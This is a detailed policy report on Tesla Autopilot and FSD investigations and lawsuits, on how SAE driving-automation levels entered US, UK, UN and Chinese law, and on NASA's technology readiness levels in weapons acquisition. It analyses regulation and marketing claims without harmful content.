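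NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after a series of crashes into parked emergency vehicles, and closed the investigation in April 2024. Its staff analysed 956 crashes, according to Quartz. In 78 of them, the driver had at least five seconds to react to a hazard but braked or steered too late or not at all, as Engadget's *NHTSA concludes Tesla Autopilot investigation after linking the system to 14 deaths* reported. In its closing summary, NHTSA identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role. It blamed weak measures to keep drivers attentive and a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do.

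On 12 December 2023, Tesla filed a defect report recalling every model with any version of Autopilot, more than 2 million cars in the United States. The remedy was a software update with stronger warnings. NHTSA noted that in the filing Tesla described Autopilot as Level 2 and conceded that its controls "may be insufficient" for a system that needs constant supervision. When NHTSA closed its main Autopilot investigation, it opened another into whether the update worked, because updated cars had also crashed.

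In February 2023, Tesla separately recalled about 363,000 cars because the FSD beta could roll through stop signs or go straight from a turn-only lane. NHTSA closed an inquiry into sudden, unexplained braking after finding a "low demonstrated hazard", but said this did not rule out a defect.

The largest jury verdict came from a crash in Florida on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot on when he bent down to find his phone. The car ran a stop sign and a red light at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, according to iFeng's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026).

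On 1 August 2025 a federal jury in Miami set compensatory damages at $129 million and found McGee 67% at fault and Tesla 33%. It added $200 million in punitive damages, so Tesla owes about $243 million. Tesla (2026) told investors in its quarterly report that the judge had rejected its request for a new trial in February, and that it had appealed in March. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia backed the appeal. They want the court to throw out the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. That limit would reduce what Tesla owes only if the court applies it to Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, about $43 million. The $200 million is 4.7 times that share but less than twice the full $129 million.

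Tesla won two jury trials over Autopilot in California in 2023. In September 2026 it settled a suit over a fatal collision with a parked fire truck, avoiding a trial about Musk's marketing claims (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*).

Several further proceedings have produced no finding on the merits. Sina's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026) carries a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua on two federal investigations of FSD, and buyers and shareholders have brought their own suits:

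| Proceeding | Started | What it concerns | Latest known step | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA, FSD in poor visibility | October 2024 | About 2.4 million cars, after four crashes | Investigation opened | Sina |
| NHTSA, FSD and traffic laws | October 2025 | 2.88 million cars; 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries | Preliminary evaluation opened | Sina |
| Buyers' class action | September 2022 | The claim that cars had the hardware for full self-driving | Appeals court threw out the class order on 16 October 2026 | Claims Journal |
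| Shareholders' class action | August 2025 | Alleged misstatements about Autopilot, FSD and Robotaxi in public filings | Tesla asked the court to dismiss it in April 2026 | Tesla |

The buyers have since asked the full appeals court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*.

### How well Tesla's safety defence holds up

Tesla argues that it tells drivers plainly what they have to do. It instructs them in the manual and on the screen to pay attention, requires them to accept a warning before they can turn on some features, and alerts them if they seem inattentive. On this view, drivers who ignore these instructions and warnings are responsible for the result.

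There is support for this, since Autopilot can be on during a crash without having caused it. The Florida jury put two-thirds of the blame on McGee, who had also been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that federal investigators found the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down in a later Texas crash that killed a 76-year-old woman in her home.

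But the warnings are also the weakest part of Tesla's defence. NHTSA complained that Autopilot would keep working in situations where its driver monitoring was too weak to keep people engaged. Better instructions would not fix that, and Tesla accepted much of the point in its recall filing. Calling the misuse "foreseeable" also shifts some responsibility back to the manufacturer, since a company can design for mistakes it knows people will make.

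Tesla told investors in its first-quarter 2026 report that, to its knowledge, no agency "in any ongoing investigation" had concluded that the company had done anything wrong. That wording excludes California's case, decided four months before the report appeared, and NHTSA's Autopilot investigation, closed two years before the report.

Tesla's raw crash statistics can't establish that Autopilot is safer than driving without it, because they don't account for where people use it. For the third quarter of 2025 the company reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot on, against one per 993,000 miles in Teslas without it. People use Autopilot mostly on motorways, where crashes per mile are rarer for everyone. When Noah Goodall, a transport researcher, adjusted earlier Tesla figures for road type and driver age in *Normalizing crash risk of partially automated vehicles under sparse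 data* (2023), the apparent advantage disappeared. His adjustment relied on outside data about who drives Teslas and where, so it doesn't show that Autopilot is dangerous.

Tesla's comparison of its cars with the national average is also misleading, because Tesla learns mainly of crashes in which an airbag or similar device goes off, while the national figures include many milder ones. Any crash rate for a Level 2 feature also measures the software and the driver supervising it together, so a good rate is not a reason to supervise less.

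### Autonowashing and "Level 2+"

Liza Dixon, who studies how people interact with automated vehicles, named this kind of marketing in *Autonowashing* (2020). She modelled the word on "greenwashing", the practice of making a product look better for the environment than it is. A company autonowashes when it makes unverified or misleading claims about how much human supervision a partly automated product needs.

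Dixon's definition rightly focuses on claims that lead drivers to think they can stop watching the road. If a company truthfully boasts that its Level 2 feature handles roundabouts better than any rival's, nobody is worse off. The term does not cover understatement, though, so it describes Tesla's website better than Uber's argument to the DMV. Applying it to a company also does not show how many drivers the company misled.

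"Level 2+" is a milder case. The chipmaker Nvidia used the label in January 2019 for a system it was offering to carmakers, and other suppliers have adopted it, as Wendling complained. It generally means a Level 2 system with extras such as more cameras, detailed maps or hands-free driving on some roads. J3016 has no such level, and a driver using a "2+" feature has the same job as a driver using any other Level 2 feature.

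The "Level 2+" label helps engineers who buy components distinguish between Level 2 systems, which range from basic lane-keeping to software that can drive across a city. It is a poor message to drivers because it implies that they are partway to the point where they may look away. The label also suits Tesla and other carmakers, since a Level 2 classification keeps a product clear of the permit rules while the plus sign suggests to buyers that it is more than Level 2.

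### What buyers, drivers and investors believed

The evidence that names affect drivers comes partly from the naming experiments described earlier, and NHTSA's crash analysis is consistent with them. The agency thought the word "Autopilot" could lead drivers to trust the system too much. McGee testified that he had expected the car to help him if he made a mistake.

This evidence does not separate the effect of marketing from the effect of experience with a system that usually works. NHTSA's crash investigations can establish that drivers were inattentive, but they are poorly suited to explaining why. A convincing test would give similar drivers the same software under different names and follow them for months on real roads.

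The evidence about buyers is weaker than the size of the dispute suggests. In the buyers' class action, a district judge had held that thousands of people were probably exposed to Tesla's hardware claim. The appeals court disagreed in October 2026 because it saw too many individual questions about what each buyer had seen. It decided only whether the buyers could sue as a group, not whether the claim was false. Still, anyone arguing that a given number of people bought cars because of a sentence on a website will face the same problem.

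Investors cared about driverless cars. Bloomberg's *Tesla Sales Outlook Darkens Despite Musk's Self-Driving Euphoria* (2026) attributed the rise in Tesla's shares in the second half of 2025 largely to Musk's talk of advances in AI and robotics, while the company was probably selling fewer cars than a year before. This is a journalist's interpretation, and it does not separate the effect of FSD from that of robots or general enthusiasm for AI. It also does not show that investors misunderstood the current product. Tesla tells investors in a footnote to its *Q1 2026 Update* (2026) that its driver assistance requires supervision and "does not make the vehicle autonomous". Many shareholders may have known this and bet on a later system.

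Part of what that bet depended on has since happened. On 3 September 2026 Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, into commercial service in Austin, Texas, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). In *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), which concerns a petition, NHTSA described Tesla's robotaxis as having an "Automated Driving System", but it has classed FSD in customers' cars as "partial automation". A shareholder who bought in 2019 now owns part of a company with driverless taxis, almost six years after Musk's first deadline, while a customer who bought a car with FSD that year still has to watch the road.

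## Laws built on the driving levels

Tesla's city-driving feature stayed outside California's permit rules because those rules start at Level 3. J3016, the SAE International standard that defines the levels, is a strange basis for a legal boundary, because SAE makes the use of its standards "entirely voluntary" and leaves users solely responsible for deciding whether a document suits their purpose. But SAE also offered the levels to lawmakers, and several American states adopted them in law.

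### How the levels entered state law

California passed its first law on automated cars in 2012, two years before SAE International published any levels. The law covered technology that can drive "without the active physical control or monitoring by a human operator", and that phrase is still in the Vehicle Code. The DMV introduced the levels in its regulations. Automotive Fleet reported that an early draft of the regulations referred to all six levels and would have restricted how companies advertised the lower ones. California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) applied to vehicles capable of Level 3, 4 or 5 as defined in the September 2016 edition of J3016, which SAE International had replaced in June 2018.

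In 2021 California's legislature wrote the levels into statute. The definition, as it appears in California Legislature's *CA AB1777*, covers a vehicle that "meets the definition of Level 3, Level 4, or Level 5" in the April 2021 edition, "as may be revised". California DMV's *Update Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2022) announced matching changes to the regulations, effective immediately. The DMV's rules also included "as may be revised" for a time, but the newest rules, in California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, cite only the April 2021 edition.

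A law that adopts every revision of the driving levels stays current, but it lets a private association's committee change who needs a permit. Citing a fixed edition leaves that decision with officials, but the definition becomes outdated over time. California's statute now adopts every revision, while its regulations cite a fixed edition.

Texas first defined automated vehicles by what they could do, then switched to SAE International's levels. The Texas Legislature's *An Act relating to automated motor vehicles*, passed in 2017, covered systems that could perform the whole driving task, and any fallback, "without any intervention or supervision by a human operator". It didn't mention levels, but requiring the system to handle fallback put the boundary roughly where SAE puts Level 4. In 2025 the Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* struck out that wording. An "automated motor vehicle" is now one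 "capable of being operated with Level 4 automation or Level 5 automation", as defined in the April 2021 edition of SAE's standard, with no provision for later editions. The Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* uses the same definition to decide which companies need authorization to carry passengers or goods without a human driver. Operating without that authorization is a crime.

The new Texas law handles Level 3 awkwardly. Its definition of an "automated driving system" includes Level 3, and such a system is legally the vehicle's operator whenever it is on. But the clause on who receives a traffic citation covers only automated motor vehicles, which start at Level 4. If a Level 3 car speeds with its system on, the clause doesn't specify who receives the ticket.

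The California Highway Patrol also uses the levels, instructing officers at any crash to ask questions that establish the highest SAE level the vehicle is capable of and the level in use at the time. Officers will often depend on drivers' answers, which the survey by Seppelt and colleagues suggests may be unreliable.

### What a Level 2 label leaves uncovered

California's newest rules require a company testing a feature at Level 3 or above to have a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. A Level 2 feature needs neither a safety case nor a permit, even if it drives across a whole city, as long as a person is supposed to supervise it.

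The DMV has made it harder for companies to understate a vehicle's level. The older rules expressly excluded driver assistance that needs constant monitoring. The new definition drops that exclusion and covers any vehicle "capable or designed with the goal of operating" at Level 3 or above. To decide whether a vehicle qualifies, the DMV may use any relevant information, including demonstrations, other agencies' reports and the media. A chief executive's prediction of Level 5 in an interview could therefore count as evidence about a feature that the company's lawyers call Level 2. The change does not affect a company that really intends its feature to need supervision, however capable the feature becomes.

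NHTSA's crash-reporting order covers part of what the states leave out. The agency first issued it in 2021. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028. The companies it names must report certain crashes if a system at Level 2 or above was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end:

| Result of the crash | Level 2 | Levels 3–5 |
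|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag going off, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle towed away, with none of the above | No report | Report within five days |
| Property damage only, if above $1,000 or in some other cases, such as a crash involving no other vehicle | No report | Monthly report |

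The order defines each level as "coterminous with" the same level in the April 2021 edition of J3016. It also counts a prototype as an automated driving system if its makers intend the finished product to be one. That rules out the argument Uber made in San Francisco, when it cited the employee behind the wheel.

NHTSA says in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that the reporting criteria are stricter for Levels 3 to 5 because of the higher level of automation and because some of these vehicles operate without a driver. This treats the levels as a measure of hazard, although they grade capability. The approach is partly reasonable, since a driverless car has nobody on board to correct its mistakes. But it means the operator of a slow Level 4 shuttle may have to report a dented bumper, while the maker of a Level 2 motorway car does not.

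Reporting rules were stricter before June 2025. Companies had one day to report the most serious crashes, and they had to report tow-away crashes at Level 2 as well as at higher levels. NHTSA found that its staff often did not follow up until several days later, so the deadline kept company employees on call at weekends for little benefit. *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, NHTSA's 2026 request to continue collecting the reports for three more years, estimates the paperwork at 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319.

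Under earlier versions of the order, some companies misreported Level 2 systems as automated driving systems, or the reverse. A carmaker with a live data connection to its cars learns of a crash almost at once, while one without may never hear of it unless the owner complains, so the better-informed company appears to have more crashes. Companies don't have to report how far their vehicles drive, so crash rates can't be calculated from these reports alone. The order also applies only after a crash and doesn't require a company to get approval before selling a Level 2 feature.

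### Drive Pilot and the cost of Level 3

Mercedes-Benz tried to sell Level 3 openly. Its Drive Pilot won approval in Germany in December 2021 under UN Regulation 157, which covers "automated lane keeping systems". The United Nations body responsible presented the regulation as the first binding international rule for Level 3, but the regulation defines the systems by what they do rather than by level. It first limited them to 60 kilometres per hour and to roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. An amendment that took effect in January 2023 raised the maximum speed to 130 kilometres per hour and allowed lane changes.

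Regulation 157 requires the car to bring itself to a stop if the driver ignores a request to take over. J3016 doesn't require this at Level 3. It mentions stopping in the lane as a "failure mitigation strategy" that a vehicle may have, so a car can be Level 3 without this protection.

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2017 to allow "highly or fully automated" driving functions. The Act takes these terms from the BASt scheme, which preceded J3016, and doesn't use SAE's numbers. Drivers may turn their attention from the road while the function is on, but they must stay alert enough to take over without delay when the system signals them to, or when it is obvious that the conditions for using it no longer hold.

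When a Mercedes crashes with Drive Pilot on, German law makes the car's registered keeper liable to injured people regardless of fault, and the keeper's insurer normally pays. The driver can avoid liability by showing that he or she was not at fault, which is easier if the system was properly in control. Mercedes is liable if its product was defective, and the insurer can try to recover the money from it. 凤凰网's *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026) oversimplifies this by saying that Mercedes bore full responsibility for accidents while Drive Pilot was on.

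Under German law, the person who switches the system on remains the driver. In Texas, the system would be the operator of the same car, and *Driving Automation Definitions* says that people at Level 3 are not driving. The level alone evidently doesn't determine who the legal driver is.

Drive Pilot let drivers look away from the road on mapped motorways in heavy traffic, in daylight and good weather. It cost between €5,000 and €9,000 in Germany. In 2023 Mercedes introduced it in Nevada and California, where buyers needed the right hardware and paid $2,500 a year, according to InsideEVs. Mercedes later raised the top speed to 95 kilometres per hour in Germany, but Carscoops reported that the American limit stayed at 60.

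Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of the revised S-Class presented in January 2026, and then out of the revised EQS. According to heise online's *Mercedes S-Class Facelift*, the system attracted too few customers because it had so many restrictions and might hand back control within seconds. heise online expected Levels 3 and 4 to return at some point. 凤凰网 reported that by November the company's technology chief, Jörg Burzer, was planning to skip Level 3 and go straight to Level 4, which he did not expect in series production until after 2030.

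The replacement, MB.Drive Assist Pro, can change lanes, cross junctions, make turns and respond to traffic lights from the start of a trip to its destination. Mercedes calls it "Level 2++", and the driver has to watch the road throughout. The S-Class now has a lower SAE level than before, although it can do much more of the driving.

Regulation was only part of the reason Mercedes paused its Level 3 system. WardsAuto reported that Mercedes had reconsidered the system's value to customers as well as the American regulatory environment, where certifying Level 3 is complex and must be repeated state by state. TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* also cites the cost of the hardware and the loss of Luminar, which supplied the laser sensors. In Germany, at least, UN rules did not limit Drive Pilot to its top speed of 95 kilometres per hour, since they had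 allowed 130 for years.

Other carmakers without the same supplier problem have also retreated from Level 3. S&P Global (2026) reports that Stellantis shelved its AutoDrive programme in 2025 and that BMW is dropping its Personal Pilot from the revised 7 Series. BMW's head of development, Joachim Post, said in March 2026 that there was too little demand to make Level 3 profitable. Compared with Level 3, Level 2 lets a carmaker offer more functions on more roads while the driver keeps the responsibility, but none of this proves that companies chose Level 2 to avoid liability.

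### Britain's legal categories and the UN regulation

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does not use SAE levels. A vehicle passes the Act's "self-driving test" if its makers designed it to travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. "Autonomously" means that equipment controls the vehicle and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately. Unlike J3016, the test covers performance as well as the makers' intention. The government, not the manufacturer, decides whether to authorise a vehicle. It must also set safety principles that aim for at least the standard of "careful and competent human drivers".

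The Act then separates journeys with a "user-in-charge", who may have to take over, from journeys without one. This division is close to the one between Levels 3 and 4, but it has legal consequences. While the system is driving, a user-in-charge cannot be prosecuted for how the vehicle drives, but remains responsible for matters such as insurance. A company called the authorised self-driving entity is accountable to the regulator for how the vehicle drives.

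The British government can reserve certain words for authorised vehicles, and a business that uses them to promote any other vehicle commits an offence. It is also an offence to promote a vehicle in a way likely to confuse users about whether it can safely drive itself. In a 2025 consultation, the government proposed reserving terms such as "self-driving" and "driverless". If it does, a British dealer probably could not sell a supervised feature under the name "Full Self-Driving", even with "(Supervised)" attached. A prosecutor relying on a reserved word would only have to show that the business had used it, whereas California needed a long hearing about what Tesla's names implied.

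The Act's drafters removed the level numbers but kept a boundary in nearly the same place, so a system that a driver must supervise still needs no authorisation. The marketing offences make it harder to sell a supervised car as self-driving, but they don't address drivers who read an honest description and stop watching the road anyway. In 2025 the government expected to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027, so there is no record yet of how well the offences work.

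A broader set of rules followed in Geneva in June 2026. China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit* (2026) describes the first UN global technical regulation on automated driving systems, developed under the joint leadership of China, the EU, the UK, the United States, Canada and Japan. Regulation 157 sets detailed conditions for one kind of feature, so regulators had to amend it before cars could go faster or change lanes. The new regulation covers how a manufacturer manages and documents safety, tests the vehicle and monitors it after sale, and how to audit each of these. It has no legal force in a country until that country writes it into national law. The term "automated driving system" also comes from J3016, where it covers Levels 3 to 5.

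A separate UN rule for supervised systems, Regulation 171, has been in force since September 2024. It sets requirements for driver assistance that controls steering and speed together, including checks that the driver is paying attention. In countries that apply it, a carmaker still needs approval for a system it declares to be Level 2. The rule will also affect Mercedes, which plans to introduce its assisted city driving in Germany from the end of 2026, according to S&P Global's *Mercedes-Benz to roll out MB. DRIVE ASSIST PRO urban driving system*.

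### China's rules on names and on safety

China published its own six-level classification, GB/T 40429, in 2021, and it took effect in March 2022. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, so at first it was voluntary, like J3016. Its levels closely resemble SAE's, but it calls Level 2 "combined driver assistance", which leaves little doubt that the human is driving.

Three people died in a Xiaomi SU7 that crashed shortly after its driver assistance handed back control. A few weeks later, in April 2025, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology called in representatives of the car industry and told them not to exaggerate what their systems could do. According to accounts of the meeting, it told companies to stop using terms such as "autonomous driving" and "smart driving" in advertisements for these systems, and to use the level and the words "combined driver assistance" instead.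 China is requiring the engineers' terms in advertisements, while Britain is reserving everyday words for the cars they accurately describe. The Chinese approach depends on buyers understanding the official term, though "assistance" is at least a clearer description than "pilot".

The ministry introduced a mandatory standard for Levels 3 and 4 in August 2026, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that it applies to passenger and goods vehicles but not to automated parking. Manufacturers will have to test in simulation, on closed sites and on roads. According to China Daily's *Safety rules for self-driving cars unveiled* (2026), the systems must be as safe as a qualified and attentive human driver doing the same task. A Level 3 car must monitor whether its driver is ready to take over and carry out a "minimum-risk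 maneuver" if the driver doesn't respond.

As with Regulation 157, the level only determines which cars the rules apply to, and the safety requirements come from elsewhere. Chinese regulators also introduced standards for Level 2 in 2026. In the first half of that year, 70.5% of new passenger cars sold had these supervised systems, so rules that began at Level 3 would have missed almost all of the automation people were using.

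### How much lock-in there has been

California is the clearest example of a rule that relied on an outdated edition of the driving levels. Its regulations used the 2016 edition of J3016 until early 2022 and never adopted the 2018 edition. The delay probably did little harm, because who needs a permit depends on whether a person has to watch the road, and the editions agree on that distinction. The DMV updated its rules within months of the legislature acting.

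Other technical details have also changed fairly easily, which suggests that the level numbers do not prevent the law from changing. NHTSA has amended its order three times since 2021, and UN negotiators more than doubled the speed limit in Regulation 157 two years after adopting it. Even Texas, whose legislature normally meets only every other year, replaced its whole definition.

The boundary between supervised and unsupervised driving has been far more stable because, as long as a human is driving, there is already somebody to license, fine and sue under ordinary law. This assumes that a supervising human is an adequate safeguard, but the evidence on attention and the crashes involving Autopilot make that doubtful for systems that rarely need help. American permit rules still depend on the assumption, which is the strongest reason to call them locked in.

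The SAE levels only partly explain why these laws exempt supervised systems. California's 2012 statute excluded such systems without mentioning a level, as did Texas's in 2017, and the British Act does so now. If legislators deleted every SAE number but kept the descriptions, most Level 2 systems would remain exempt. Europe and China reduced the gap by adding duties for supervised systems, which did not require changing the classification.

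The level numbers made it easier for Texas to treat Level 3 differently from Level 4, and they allowed agencies in different states to ask companies the same question.

If the revision of J3016 now under way changes Level 3, it will test these laws more than earlier revisions did. California's statute would adopt the new definition automatically, while California's regulations, the Texas statute and NHTSA's order would keep the definition from April 2021. The same feature could then have two legal levels, even if the carmaker had not changed its software.

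## Technology readiness levels in spacecraft, weapons and research funding

American law on weapons programmes is also based on an engineers' scale, the technology readiness level (TRL), although Congress copied a phrase from it without the numbers. NASA, the US space agency, devised the scale for its own use, to grade the maturity of a technology from 1 to 9. Armies, oil companies and research funders have since adopted it, and in the European Union a level can decide who is eligible for a grant.

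### From flight readiness to nine levels

Before a launch, NASA's engineers hold a flight readiness review to check that the vehicle is fit to fly. *From NASA to EU* (Héder, 2017) recounts that in 1969, while NASA was planning space stations to follow the Apollo programme, its planners proposed a similar review for technology not yet built into a vehicle. Stan Sadin of NASA drew up the first technology readiness scale, with seven levels, in 1974, according to EARTO (2014), the European association of research and technology organisations.

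NASA needed the scale because its research groups often developed devices that the intended missions then didn't use. When managers compared successful and failed transfers, they found that the successful research projects had brought their technology close to flight readiness before handing it over. Sadin and two colleagues published the seven levels in 1989, in a paper that also proposed developing some technologies before any mission had asked for them. These technologies had no flight to prove them, so NASA needed another way to record their progress.

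Under the 1989 scheme, managers set a different minimum level for each type of part, a rule that most later users have dropped. Electronics could fly at level 5, after ground tests in simulated conditions, but propulsion had to reach at least level 6 and preferably level 7, which then meant proven in space.

John Mankins, also at NASA, added levels 8 and 9, and the agency was using all nine by 1991. His 1995 white paper described each level with examples and typical costs. The table paraphrases NASA's definitions as *Technology readiness levels at 40* (Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar, 2015) reproduces them. Alongside, it gives the shorter wording of Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, from the European Commission study *Scaling up ideas* (Trucco, van Lopik and Zanobetti, 2025).

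| TRL | What engineers have shown, under NASA's definitions | Horizon Europe's wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The basic principles hold | Basic principles observed |
| 2 | Someone has worked out a concept or a use | Technology concept formulated |
| 3 | Analysis and experiments support the critical function | Experimental proof of concept |
| 4 | A component, or a rough bench assembly of it, works in a laboratory | Technology validated in a lab |
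| 5 | The component or bench assembly works in a relevant environment | Technology validated in a relevant environment |
| 6 | A model or prototype of a system or subsystem works in a relevant environment | Technology demonstrated in a relevant environment |
| 7 | A prototype of the system works in space or wherever it is meant to operate | System prototype demonstration in an operational environment |
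| 8 | The finished system has passed its qualification tests | System completed and qualified |
| 9 | The finished system has carried out successful missions | Actual system proven in an operational environment |

### The relevant environment

A relevant environment reproduces the conditions that matter to a technology but need not be the real place. For a hypothetical coolant pump on a Moon lander, these conditions might be vacuum, extreme cold and the shaking of a launch. The pump is at TRL 4 when it works on a laboratory bench and at TRL 5 when it works in a cold vacuum chamber. A prototype of the whole cooling system, including the pump, is at TRL 6 when it works in the chamber and at TRL 7 when it works in space.

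TRL 5 differs from TRL 4 only in the test environment. At TRL 6, the environment can stay the same as at TRL 5, but the test is of a working subsystem instead of a part. For a spacecraft, TRL 6 is also the last level before somebody has to pay for a test in space.

Horizon Europe's wording loses the difference between levels 5 and 6. Both levels refer to "technology", so an applicant has to decide whether an experiment "validated" or "demonstrated" it. NASA's fuller wording does not prevent disagreements either. A risk manager at the aircraft maker Bombardier told Olechowski and colleagues that after reading the same definition, one reviewer asks for a specific test while another thinks a simulation is enough. The developers and managers in the 2009 survey described earlier disagreed over the same phrase.

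### A gate for weapons programmes

In the late 1990s the Pentagon planned to raise its investment in new weapons to about $60 billion in fiscal year 2001, 40% more than in 1997, and expected better and cheaper weapons in half the time. The General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), which audits the government for Congress, concluded that the military's usual way of managing programmes would not achieve this. GAO's *Best Practices* (1999) cited the example of leading commercial firms, which let a new technology mature before including it in a product.

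The Department of Defense did not use TRLs at the time, so the auditors graded its technologies themselves. According to Héder, they found that programmes had taken on technologies ranging from TRL 2 to TRL 9. Most of the extra cost and delay came from closing the gap between an immature technology and what the weapon needed. The Comanche helicopter and an anti-tank munition called BAT had each taken about twice as long and cost about twice as much as expected.

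Héder reports that GAO recommended a minimum of TRL 7. The department began requiring TRLs in new programmes in 2001, but settled on a lower level for Milestone B, the decision that commits the most money to development and allows a programme to start engineering the actual weapon. Under the department's guidelines, as Olechowski and colleagues describe them, a programme should be at TRL 4 at Milestone A, TRL 6 at Milestone B and TRL 7 at Milestone C, before production.

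Congress wrote the Milestone B test into law in January 2006. The official responsible had to certify, among other things, that the programme's technology had been "demonstrated in a relevant environment". The phrase comes from the definition of TRL 6, but the law contains no level numbers. It also omits the requirement that separates TRL 6 from TRL 5, which is that the thing tested must be a prototype of a system or subsystem. The Defense Department's guidelines supplied that requirement.

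Congress and the department have changed the test several times since. In 2009 Congress required the department's research director to review the technology independently. Two years later the department decided assessments had become too complex and expensive. It kept them mandatory only at Milestone B for major programmes and moved responsibility for them from a science and technology executive to the programme's manager, according to Cheng, Xing and Song, in *A Contrastive Study of Standard Specification for Technology Readiness Assessment*. The manager knows the technology well but also wants the programme to continue.

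For years the law also allowed waivers for critical national security objectives, but a programme with a waiver had to carry a prominent notice in its budget documents that it had not met the requirements. In December 2024 Congress replaced "certification required" with "factors to be considered" and removed the waiver, according to the amendment history in the U.S. Code's *Major defense acquisition programs*. Under the text in the U.S. Code's *Title 10 Armed Forces*, the official now confirms that the listed factors "were considered", including a demonstration in a relevant environment. Read literally, this lets an official consider a prototype's failed tests and still approve the programme, with no notice in the budget.

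Another defence act in December 2025 overhauled how the department buys major systems and organised the work around portfolios, as Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) explains. It kept the engineers' phrase "relevant environment". This is an unusual form of lock-in, if it is lock-in at all, because the phrase has stayed in the law for two decades while Congress has removed most of the consequences of failing the test.

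### Evidence on cost and delay

The best-known figures come from a 2007 GAO assessment of 62 weapons programmes, which Olechowski and colleagues summarise. Programmes whose technologies had reached TRL 7 or higher when system development began finished practically on time and on budget. In programmes with less mature technologies, development costs grew by 32% on average, unit costs rose by 30%, and schedules slipped by 20 months. In a 2015 study of 37 weapon systems, Katz and others also found that technology maturity had a statistically significant effect on schedule overruns.

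The 2007 figures support the level GAO first recommended more strongly than the one the department adopted. A programme whose technologies were at exactly TRL 6 would have met the department's expectation for Milestone B but still fallen in the group with the large overruns.

More testing might not have prevented the overruns. A programme that depends on immature technology is usually attempting something new, and ambitious programmes may run late for other reasons, such as changing requirements. Waiting for TRL 7 also takes time and money, and a count that starts with system development leaves out whatever a programme spent on waiting.

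In 2011, Azizian and others found no significant correlation between holding a formal readiness assessment and system quality or programme performance. This is compatible with the other results, because immature technology can delay a weapon whether or not a committee has graded it. The grade helps only if somebody then postpones the programme or chooses a different technology.

### Ten components and one number

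Suppose a Moon lander has ten components. Nine have flown on successful missions and are at TRL 9. The tenth is a new landing engine that has worked only as a small experiment and is at TRL 3. The lander cannot fly because it has no usable landing engine, yet its average TRL is (9 × 9 + 3) / 10 = 8.4, which suggests a vehicle between qualified and proven. A second lander with all ten components at TRL 8 is far closer to launch, although its average is only 8.0.

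Since TRLs only rank stages, the average has no clear meaning. Many organisations use the "weakest link" instead and give a system the level of its least mature part. The first lander is then at TRL 3, which is the right warning. But this method can exaggerate a problem. An engineering manager at BP described a blowout preventer, the device that seals an oil well in an emergency, that needed new valves. The valves were at TRL 3 because nobody had tested them under the sea, so the whole device fell to TRL 3 and, the manager said, "Management gets a minor stroke." Tests in a pressure chamber could have raised the valves to TRL 5 with little effort, while a new rocket engine at TRL 3 might need years to get that far.

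NASA's 1989 rule avoided both mistakes because it did not assign a level to the vehicle as a whole. Managers listed the components and checked each against the minimum for its type. The lander's radio might pass at TRL 5, while its engine would need to reach 6 or 7. This takes more work because people must first agree on a minimum for every type of part.

The lander's nine proven components may not be at TRL 9 either. Under NASA's systems engineering handbook, a component keeps TRL 9 only if an identical unit has operated in an identical configuration and environment. A unit that has worked in the same environment but in a different configuration is at TRL 5. If all nine parts are arranged in a new way on the lander, they fall to TRL 5 and the average drops from 8.4 to (9 × 5 + 3) / 10 = 4.8, even though the parts are unchanged.

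The drop makes sense because a TRL records what people have demonstrated about a technology *in a particular use*. The drop is easy to overlook because a supplier can truthfully advertise a part as "flight proven" to a customer who plans to use it differently. NASA staff told Olechowski and colleagues that the agency was still considering whether one new part in a TRL 9 vehicle should lower the whole vehicle's level, even though its guidance implied that it should.

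### What a TRL leaves out

Even if all ten technologies in a lander had correctly been rated at readiness level 9, the lander might not work, because each rating covers a single technology. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter after some components used metric units and others imperial ones. As Héder points out, the individual technologies were mature, and the failure lay in the connection between them. A systems engineer at Alstom, which makes power equipment, told Olechowski and colleagues that a technology isn't ready "unless it integrates with what's around it", but the company had not managed to include integration in its procedure.

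A TRL also does not measure how much work remains. Mankins expected costs to multiply from one level to the next and to peak at TRL 8. A chief scientist at Boeing, looking back in 2008, concluded that most projects reach TRL 6 before committing even 10% of their total funds. An investor who hears "TRL 6 out of 9" could easily but wrongly think that two-thirds of the work is done. Mankins later proposed a separate measure of how hard the next stage of research would be, but few companies use it.

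Technology readiness levels measure whether a technology does its job, not whether it is safe. A technology can work reliably and still harm people, as leaded petrol did for decades before governments banned it.

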